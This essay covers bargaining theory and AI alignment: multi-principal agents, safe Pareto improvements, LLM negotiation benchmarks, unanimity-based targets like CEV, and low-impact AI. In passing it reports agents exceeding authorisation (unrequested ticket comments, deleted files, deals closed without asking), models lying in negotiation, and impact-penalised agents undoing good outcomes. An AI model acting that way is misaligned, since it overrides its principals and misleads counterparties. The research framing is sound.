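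Suppose they have narrowed the choice to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and are willing to draw lots between them. If they apply each solution to this choice, the Nash solution selects itself, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects a lottery with a 53% chance of the Nash solution. This self-consistency is an advantage of the Nash solution, but Ben has no reason to care about it if it leaves him with a smaller share.

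*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme 1986) offers a way to stop the regress. Each of two people names a bargaining solution. If the solutions lead to different outcomes, neither person may then receive more than their own solution gave them. They apply their solutions again to the reduced set of outcomes, and repeat this until the difference disappears.

Suppose Ana names the Nash solution and Ben names Kalai–Smorodinsky. Ana's solution gives her 0.667 in every round, because her preferred outcome remains available. Ben's solution first gives her 0.618. But Ben is then limited to a utility of at most 0.618, so his solution gives Ana 0.644 in the next round, then 0.656, then 0.661, approaching the 0.667 she would get if he had also named the Nash solution. Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both people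 name it, neither can gain by naming another.

The proof in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* assumes that people can name only solutions that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant, and that don't penalise anyone for facing a more risk-averse opponent. Ben therefore can't name the egalitarian solution, and Ana can't name the unweighted sum or a rule that gives her everything. Trockel removes this restriction in *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution*, using a related game in which people can name any solution. His version works for any number of people and also leads to the Nash solution.

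A more serious limitation is that Ana and Ben must first accept van Damme's procedure for reconciling their choices, and other procedures exist. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, reconcile conflicting proposals by improving the disagreement point step by step until no waste is left. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg 1997) studies a procedure in which each person does best to name the rule that gives them everything, whatever the other names. This leads to a compromise called the discrete Raiffa solution, which gives Ana 0.630. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg 1997) presents a procedure that leads to the egalitarian solution, which gives Ana 0.618 on the original scales. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can end in a wasteful outcome for some pairs of solutions, and proposed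 a repair.

Ana will therefore want van Damme's procedure, and Ben will want one of the others. They still disagree about whether she gets 0.618 or 0.667 of the unit, and a further theorem about procedures would only add another disagreement. In practice, one of them may give way because the difference is not worth more argument. For Ana, it is about 7% of what she would get under the Nash solution. They may also follow a local custom or let someone else decide. An adviser can recommend any of these to both of them if each prefers it to continuing the argument, but unanimity does not determine which one he should propose.

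## AI agents that serve several principals

Ana and Ben could let an AI system settle their dispute, but they would first have to agree on its instructions. An AI's principals are the people or groups it acts for. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what two principals with different aims could agree to have one machine do. He was thinking of nations that could share a very powerful AI or race to build their own, but a couple with a household robot face the same question. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed the answer further.

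The obvious design is for the machine to maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with a fixed weight for each principal. Harsanyi showed that if the principals share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some choice of weights. A policy here is a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe. When the principals' beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave all of them worse off than they need to be.

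### The cake and the shifting weights

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

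0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

so both prefer this policy.

No robot with fixed weights will follow it. Suppose Alice's utility has weight *r* and Bob's has weight 1 − *r*. Once the robot sees the cake, giving it all to Alice scores 30*r*, giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. These scores don't depend on the colour, so the robot splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to one person. Ties don't help either. If *r* is exactly 1/3, the robot could use the colour to choose between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice would never expect more than 20.

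Critch's theorem describes what the robot has to do instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the robot always chooses the action with the largest value of

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

*P*₁ is the probability the first principal's beliefs assign to everything the robot has observed so far, given the robot's actions. *E*₁ is the utility this principal would expect from the action after learning what the robot has observed. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are defined the same way for the second principal. Each principal's weight therefore grows or shrinks according to how well his or her beliefs predicted the robot's observations. The result also holds for more than two principals.

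The cake shows why. Alice and Bob choose a policy before they see the cake, so a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what they expect at that point. Alice multiplies her utility from a red cake by 0.9, and Bob multiplies his by 0.1. The part of the sum that concerns red cakes is therefore

0.9 × *w*₁ × (Alice's utility) + 0.1 × *w*₂ × (Bob's utility).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and the robot gives her the whole cake. The shifts multiply, so if they had made the same predictions about three separate cakes and all three were red, her weight would be 729 times his.

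Bob agrees to this because he expects to win. Once he sees a red cake, he has no reason to want the robot to carry out the policy. Critch and Russell accept that the principals must be willing to keep their contract after it has settled their bets. As with Ana and Ben's football bet, an AI with its own estimate of the odds could not sincerely recommend the policy to both Alice and Bob.

Critch points out that such a machine behaves as if it were learning whose values are correct. He suggests that a person who shifted her priorities in this way might feel that she was finding the answer to a moral question. A value sceptic can say more simply that Alice's weight rises because she and Bob chose a policy under which it would. The red cake shows that Alice is the better forecaster, but it doesn't show that her wants matter more.

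### The starting weights

The theorem leaves the starting weights open. In the cake example, they lead to five different policies:

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | split | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 18% to 82% | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | all to Alice | split | 29 | 18 |
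| above 95% | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

All five policies are Pareto-optimal, including the two that give one person everything. If either person could insist on an equal split, worth 20 to each, only the middle policy would be acceptable to both. But the theorem doesn't include such a baseline. Critch lists adding one as unfinished work, along with the problem of honesty. For example, Alice might exaggerate how well she would do without Bob to get a larger starting weight.

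### Training one model on conflicting preferences

Companies that train a chatbot for many users also have to decide how much weight to give each user's preferences. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to build a scoring system, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If users disagree, a single set of scores can hide what a minority wants.

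Some researchers therefore estimate separate scores for different groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trains the model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong et al., 2024) analyses several objectives, including a product of scores like the one in the Nash solution.

Suppose a company can release one of three versions of its chatbot. Each number is how much a group's average score would rise compared with the existing version.

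| Version | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| L | 6 | 3 | 9 | **18** | 3 |
| M | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

All three versions are Pareto-optimal, and each objective selects a different one. If we triple the second group's scores, the sum selects M instead of K and the worst-off objective selects L instead of M, but the product still selects L. As in Ana and Ben's bargaining problem, the sum and the worst-off objective require an interpersonal comparison, while the product requires only a baseline. If the company measured gains from an older version that suited the second group less well, adding 3 to each of that group's scores, the product would select K.

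The standard statistical model gives the scores a natural scale of sorts, on which a gap of one point between two answers means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A group whose members choose consistently will therefore have larger gaps than a group whose members often waver. But consistent people don't necessarily care more about the answers, so using this scale to compare groups is a convention of the kind Robbins described. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue that combining people's preferences in general only relocates deep normative commitments, often opaquely, and does not avoid them.

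### Changing the instructions of separate agents

Principals who cannot agree on how to weight their interests may each prefer their own AI. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, asked how such principals could avoid the worst outcomes without predicting what their agents would do. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to handle the dispute. Each representative can demand the desert or give it up, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both will have one.

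| Choices | Payoffs if both have armies | Payoffs if neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Both give it up | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If the governments only forbade armies, demanding the desert would be safe, so both representatives would always demand it. A country that had expected the other to back down would then get 1 instead of 2. So the governments forbid armies and also tell their representatives to treat a clash without armies as if it were as bad as war. The representatives now face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise the payoffs don't change. Each government's instructions apply only if the other government gives the same ones.

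Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because every principal does at least as well as under default play, no matter how that play would have gone. If each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't need to know these probabilities. An adviser can recommend the change to both without knowing which would have won, so the own-reasons argument applies.

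The result assumes that the agents never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language models if the wording of a problem affects what they do. The principals must also be able to bind their agents. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that people can verify afterwards.

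Using default play as the baseline preserves whatever advantages the principals already have. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) mentions two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each side the chance it would have had of winning. If the stronger side would have won 80% of the time, it keeps an 80% chance of getting the territory. Both avoid the war, but each still has a reason to build up its army before they agree on the odds.

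Principals may also have several safe Pareto improvements available and can disagree about which to adopt. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested different kinds on randomly generated games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games per size. Letting the principals pay each other made safe Pareto improvements more common and the gains larger. But it also tended to make choosing among them a harder bargaining problem, since payments can shift gains from one principal to another.

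Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found a way for principals to gain by betting with an outsider. Suppose two agents are playing Chicken, where a crash is worth −9 to each principal and any other outcome is worth 6 to the two of them together. The principals agree that if their agents' choices would lead to a crash, they will instead choose a harmless outcome worth 6 and pay the outsider 24. Their total is then −18, the same as in a crash, so the agents have no reason to play differently. An outsider who thinks the chance of a crash is 1 in 36 should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for this promise. The principals split that money and keep it whatever happens, while the outsider may lose the bet. The scheme requires a form of payment that everyone values at the same constant rate.

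### What agents that read each other's code can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider principals who, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's, estimate how their agents will play. The agents are computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both principals get nothing. This can happen if each principal expects the other's assistant to give way and tells her own to insist on her favourite slot.

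The principals can add a renegotiation step to their programs:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists the improvements it would accept, which can depend on the other program's code.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

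DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each principal expects to do at least as well with a program that renegotiates. They also show that principals have no reason to reject lists that guarantee each of them at least the lowest payoff she would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each principal.

The proof assumes that the programs can read each other perfectly and that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. It also assumes that principals are certain other programs won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that they choose to renegotiate when they expect it to make no difference. The punishment assumption is the most questionable, because a principal might want a reputation for never giving way.

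The guarantee can also be worth very little. When Ana and Ben divide one unit of a good, some Pareto-optimal outcomes give Ana nothing and others give Ben nothing. So each is guaranteed only zero, the same as they would get without an agreement. The guarantee is worth more if failing to agree means war, because each side then does at least as well as if it had given up everything without a fight.

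### How language models negotiate

Researchers have begun to measure how much of the available joint gain AI negotiators achieve. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on negotiation exercises from business school courses, in which neither side knows the other's preferences. In an exercise about a job offer with several terms to settle, pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, or 90% with extra software that helped them track the talks and plan. Developers have since released stronger models.

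A later experiment, *Mind or Message?* (2026), found more waste. Its 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96% of the time, but their average deal lost about a fifth of the available joint value. Fewer than 1% of the deals were Pareto-optimal. The two sides wanted the same thing on one issue, yet only about 23% of the deals included it.

To calculate a share of joint gains, researchers add one side's points to the other's, which requires an interpersonal comparison. Checking whether a deal is Pareto-optimal doesn't require one, but a deal that falls just short counts as a failure, just as a very wasteful one does.

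Better information about the other side may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that were told what the other side wanted modeled that side accurately but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final terms more than the two sides' priorities did. Asking agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient. These results also cast some doubt on the assumption that agents will play games with the same structure in the same way.

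In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people represented by stronger models usually got better deals. Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In the version whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In other versions, Anthropic gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. The employees hardly noticed the difference and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic did not measure how much of the possible joint gain the agents had found.

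Other experiments had similar results. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Chinese model Qwen got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports lopsided results when leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with one another. But a model's share also depends on its role. All 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) got more of the gain as sellers than as buyers.

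The kind of negotiation matters too. When GPT-5 negotiated with business students over the price of a property, it took 60% of the gain on average. In a job negotiation with several terms, it took 46%, which was not significantly different from half. Zhu and colleagues also found that when two models negotiated, the one that lied more tended to get a larger share.

A person who gets a small share because her agent is weak may still prefer the deal to no deal, and if so, it is a Pareto improvement for the two parties. The unanimity rule then gives her no grounds to object to the size of her share. But her agent's acceptance doesn't prove that she prefers the deal. Most models in *PieArena* never accepted terms worse than walking away, though one, ERNIE 4.5, did so about 5% of the time. Those exercises also gave the agents the exact value of each outcome, whereas Anthropic's agents relied on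 interviews with employees that lasted less than ten minutes. They closed deals without asking the employees first, and one bought its principal a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

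## Whether an AI bound by unanimity could act at all

A deal in Anthropic's experiment needed only two agents to agree, but an AI powerful enough to reshape the world would affect everyone alive. One proposal is to let such an AI do only what nobody would oppose. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) suggested a version of this in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), which outlines his plan for using advanced AI safely. He wrote that world-changing projects should come "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He called this an ethical obligation, which an error theorist can't accept, but he also gave the practical reason that engineers and governments need to work together without hiding their goals.

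### Threats in a parliament of delegates

The proposal is easiest to understand as a repair to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humankind would want if people were much wiser. According to the online encyclopedia Arbital's article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act to the extent that most people would then want the same things. Since even much wiser people might disagree, a later version gives each person a delegate in a kind of parliament. The delegates negotiate on the assumption that a lottery will pick one of them to decide everything if they fail to agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had originally devised this parliament for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

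The lottery gives majorities a reason to compromise, but the researcher Thomas Cederborg pointed out that it also rewards people who want to harm others. Yudkowsky accepted this in a note that he added to the article in 2023. In his example, 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Suppose that the other 99% would create Heaven for everyone, and that getting nothing counts as 0. Each of the 99% can then expect

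0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from the lottery. This is worse than nothing, so they would let the 1% have the entire future in return for a promise not to create Hell. If Hell were only 10 times as bad as Heaven is good, the 99% could expect 0.89 and would give up at most 11% of what Heaven is worth to them. The more harm people want to do, the more they can demand.

Davidad's plan also used a random dictator as its disagreement point. When Cederborg raised the problem, Davidad replied that he had meant for the randomly chosen person to pick only from Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Hell isn't one of them, because its victims would rather have no superintelligence. The worst the 99% could face is then 0 instead of −100, so they would not have to make concessions to anyone to avoid hell.

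### Two fanatics and an empty list

Cederborg agreed that this rule would rule out Hell, but he argued that it would rule out everything else too. He imagines two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who each believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. Each would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. They disagree about who the heretics are, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Neither considers himself a heretic, so each is a heretic to the other. Suppose that neither will accept being punished.

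1. If the AI punishes nobody, Gregg and Jeff both prefer a world without it.
2. If it punishes everyone on Gregg's list, it punishes Jeff, who prefers a world without it.
3. If it punishes everyone on Jeff's list, it punishes Gregg, who prefers a world without it.
4. If it punishes only some of the heretics on a list, the fanatic who drew up that list still objects.

Therefore, no way of using the AI is a Pareto improvement on having no AI. One fanatic and one heretic who refuses punishment would be enough for this result. With two lists that cover everyone, any improvement in anybody's life is something one of the fanatics opposes for its own sake.

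Here, one person demands exactly what another refuses, so no option is a unanimous improvement. Unlike in the coin-toss calculations, looking through more options won't help the group find one, and a more intelligent AI wouldn't find one either.

Cederborg thinks such views can be ordinary. Many people believe that someone who could easily stop or report a terrible crime but doesn't is deeply unethical. Many also care a great deal about who holds power. Very few would rather have no superintelligence than one that spares heretics, whatever else it offered, but the rule fails if even one person among 8 billion has that preference.

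### Doing nothing and having nothing to do

Cederborg goes further in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), arguing that if the group is large, anything a powerful AI does, including doing nothing, will make things worse for someone. He concludes that the rule permits no action at all and is therefore not a coherent proposal.

Whether he is right depends on the baseline, and on whether anyone objects to an AI that sits idle.

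| Baseline | Objections | What the veto rule permits once the AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | Someone objects even to an idle AI | nothing |
| The AI exists but does nothing | Someone objects to every action | doing nothing |
| Either of these | Some actions meet no objection | those actions |

Cederborg's conclusion holds in the first row. The baseline there is a world without the AI, which the AI may be unable to restore once it exists. The rule would clearly have forbidden building the AI if its builders had applied it before they started.

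In the second row, inaction is the baseline, so the veto rule permits it. A patient whom an idle AI could have cured is worse off than if it had acted, but no worse off than in the baseline. Cederborg's claim that inaction harms somebody may still be true, but it is then an objection to the choice of baseline, much like Rae's complaint that government inaction is also a policy. The result against the patient follows from the veto rule alone, not from the Pareto principle.

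### Whether the fanatics would hold out

One reader replied to Cederborg that people who dislike each other can often still make a deal. In the reader's example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a machine that can make 20 cakes. The fanatic gains one unit from each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and everyone is better off. The fanatic would also enjoy seeing the heretics tortured, but the deal doesn't require it.

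This works, but it leaves the heretics with fewer cakes. Ten people without grudges could have had two each. Here, the fanatic would prefer no cakes at all if the heretics got more than about 1.1 each. The no-harm baseline stops him from threatening them, but his veto still gets him more than half the cakes.

The same reader doubted that Gregg's kind of objection would survive the reflection that CEV requires. Heretics already go unpunished, and fanatics already put up with trade that benefits them. Someone who knew the truth about the universe might also come to find the word "heretic" meaningless. The reader saw a 20% chance that such objections would leave no Pareto improvements.

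Cederborg answered that the fanatic objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, not to heretics going unpunished, which also happens in the baseline. Learning new facts might not change a value like that, and one person in billions who kept it could block the AI. The reader eventually accepted that this argument works when the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, and suggested using an idle AI as the baseline instead, so that nobody could object just because the AI exists. Cederborg replied with another fanatic, who doesn't mind an AI that never acts but does mind one that acts and spares heretics. The reader found this fanatic less convincing.

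Nobody can settle by argument how many such people there are, or how many would remain after ideal reflection. Even if reflection would change Gregg's mind, an AI that counted him as agreeing would be overriding his actual preferences, perhaps for good reasons.

### Agents that paid for their side effects

Computer scientists faced a similar choice of baseline when they tried to build AI that would do a task and otherwise leave the world alone. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that such an AI should maximise

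*u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world and *μ* determines how much impact counts. To measure impact, designers have to say what they are comparing the world with.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested three baselines on simple agents that moved around a grid. One grid was a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. In another, a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earned a reward for removing it.

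| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | how things were when it began | took the sushi away so that the customer couldn't eat it |
| Inaction | how things would be if it had never acted | rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | how things would be if it had skipped its latest action | did neither |

The two kinds of bad behaviour appeared with most, though not all, of the impact measures tested. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent resisted changes that other people were making for themselves. With the inaction baseline, the unbroken vase kept counting as a deviation, so the agent scored higher if it undid the rescue after collecting the reward. An AI doctor with this baseline might cure a patient and then make sure that he died when he would have died without treatment.

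Stepwise inaction avoids this by updating the baseline after every step, just as Ana and Ben's bet became the baseline once they had placed it. But Krakovna and colleagues noted that "doing nothing" can be a strange standard. If an AI is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A terrible baseline makes almost any action look harmless, and it would also make unanimity easier to reach. Cederborg argues, though, that two sufficiently extreme fanatics could block every improvement even if everyone in the baseline felt as though they were on fire.

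Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, showed when such an agent gives up on its task. They penalised each action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of randomly generated goals. Doing nothing carried no penalty. Reaching the assigned goal earned 1 point but ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no goals at all, so it paid the full penalty. With a penalty weight of *λ*, finishing the task was worth

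1 − *λ*.

At their usual weight of 0.67 the agent gained 0.33 by finishing. At any weight above 1 it never finished.

A veto is stricter than any of these weights because no benefit can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. An agent under a strict rule against irreversible changes can never break an egg, however much somebody wants breakfast. If such changes are only penalized, the agent can break the eggs and still avoid breaking a vase. But someone has to decide how much breakfast is worth compared with an egg, and when the gains and losses fall on different people, that decision requires an interpersonal comparison. Designers who want a useful agent therefore have to make the comparisons that unanimity let Robbins's followers avoid.

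Davidad's plan includes a penalty of this type, for diverging from a world in which powerful AI systems take no action. He saw that an AI might then try to control people so that they behaved as forecast. He proposed leaving the AI deeply uncertain about what people would do, so that not interfering would be its safest way to stay close to that baseline.

Recent tests of language models mostly address a simpler question, whether the user authorised what the agent did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as also commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though developers have since released newer models. When a request was ambiguous and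 the model should have asked what the user meant, it went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for similar failures, such as deleting unrelated files while completing a harmless task.

Checking whether an action was authorised is much easier than comparing its outcome with what would have happened otherwise. But authorisation requires the consent of only one principal. If a user tells an agent to move a meeting to seven in the morning, the agent passes the test even if everyone else invited would have objected.

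### What each way out adds

The simplest way to permit more actions is to count fewer people. Davidad expected governments to negotiate the goals of a world-changing AI project, which would reduce the number of vetoes from billions to fewer than 200. Even so, if each of 193 governments had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 14% of the time. Their citizens would also have no vetoes. Small groups can also contain hostile people. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that five people sharing cake and spankings could get a poor outcome if one of them is a sadist.

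The smallest possible group is a single principal. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, another reader argued that the first very capable AI systems will probably just follow instructions, partly because their builders would rather have them serve the builders' goals than everyone's. A value sceptic should find this plausible. Cederborg answered that people could still later build an AI to serve all of humanity. Arbital also recommends starting with an AI that does limited tasks and attempting CEV only afterwards.

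Another way out is to ignore hostile preferences. This would remove Gregg's wish to see heretics suffer, but Cederborg doubts that it would make the list much longer. In one of his examples, builders in ancient Egypt took stones from a ruined temple to make a newer one, which later fell down too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather have no superintelligence than one that failed in this duty. Neither wishes anyone harm, but both temples need the same stones.

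Cederborg suggests giving each person influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Under one version, the AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of it. This rule would protect heretics, and it resembles the private sphere in Sen's paradox. Gregg has no reason of his own to accept it, so it requires the same kind of premise as the filters of Harsanyi, Dworkin and Chang. It also wouldn't settle the dispute over the temple, which isn't about any person.

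Lowering the threshold solves the problems raised by Gregg, Jeff, Intef and Ahmose. If 99.9% support were enough, a plan could go ahead against the wishes of up to 8 million people, which is probably far more than the number of uncompromising fanatics. But a threshold takes no account of why people object, so an AI that can ignore a fanatic who demands that Dave be punished can also ignore Dave. Cederborg gives the extreme case of a 51% majority who agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. Under any voting rule that picks the option that beats every alternative one-on-one, the AI would have to hurt the minority as much as it could. In ordinary politics the majority would hold back for fear of a civil war, but a powerful AI might remove that risk.

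CEV is meant to avoid this problem by giving weight to how strongly people feel. Arbital suggests that a small group who strongly oppose cruelty to animals should prevail over a majority who would gain little from it. Under CEV, the AI should also leave people to choose for themselves where their wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings. But weighing strength of feeling requires interpersonal comparisons, and leaving people alone doesn't help when somebody objects to leaving them alone.

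People might instead agree on a procedure before they know what it will select. Arbital compares this with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. Each accepts the method because he expects it to prove him right, and agreeing is easier before the AI answers. Many people might accept CEV for the same reason. Gregg probably wouldn't, because he can already see that most procedures will spare the heretics. He is in the same position as Cleo when she knows she will lose every vote, and an AI that followed the procedure anyway would be acting without his consent.

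### Abundance and cheap bargains

A more optimistic view is that AI could create so much wealth that most conflicts become easy to settle. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls such a future "Paretotopia". In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that when resources are about to grow enormously, people gain far more from sharing the growth safely than from fighting over it.

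For example, suppose two countries each control half of the world's resources, and each doubling of a country's resources is worth the same to it. The countries can share future growth equally, or one can try to seize everything and keep only its present resources if it fails. If total resources are going to grow by 50%, trying to seize everything is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 63%. If they are going to grow a thousandfold, the chance of failure must be below 9%.

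Drexler's argument appeals to what each country already wants, so a value sceptic can use it. It also implies that more changes would be Pareto improvements, because there is more to offer people who would otherwise lose. A comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* adds that people's preferences are mostly about their own lives, and that the universe has enough room for them to live in very different ways.

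But abundance helps only with wants that more resources can satisfy. It can't produce a second set of the original temple stones or make everyone richer than their neighbours, and Pigou thought being richer than others was much of what rich people enjoyed about their wealth. Abundance may even strengthen Gregg's objection, since heretics would also live well in a world of plenty.

AI agents could also make it much cheaper to find and negotiate deals. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). An airport that wants to add night flights can't haggle with 50,000 households today, but its agent might be able to offer each household's agent a separate payment. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They also expect problems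 such as markets congested with automated offers, and they treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

Lower bargaining costs would help most with changes like the night flights, where nearly every objector would accept some payment. Many such deals probably fail now only because arranging them costs too much. Lower costs would not by themselves stop households from exaggerating how much they hate the noise, which is the problem behind Mailath and Postlewaite's result for large groups. Nor would lower costs win the consent of someone who would refuse any payment.

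### Acceptable to a very wide range of people

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, uses a looser standard than unanimity. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and take seriously the views of those who would object. It adds that this does not mean pleasing everyone.

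An objection therefore counts but can't block an action by itself, so the model can act. The constitution also treats refusing to help as a choice with its own downsides, so inaction isn't the default as it is under the veto rule. The standard also depends on what people could reasonably accept rather than what they prefer. Gregg's demand would count for little, because most people would think it unreasonable to insist on punishing heretics. Cleo's objection to Q is harder to assess. She prefers S, but someone else might think she could reasonably accept a small loss so that Ana and Ben can gain.

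Under unanimity, Cleo's own preference would settle whether she counts as an objector, whereas under Anthropic's standard Claude has to judge whether she does, using ideas about reasonableness from its training. An error theorist who likes the results can support that arrangement, but can't tell Cleo that it only gives her what she already wants.
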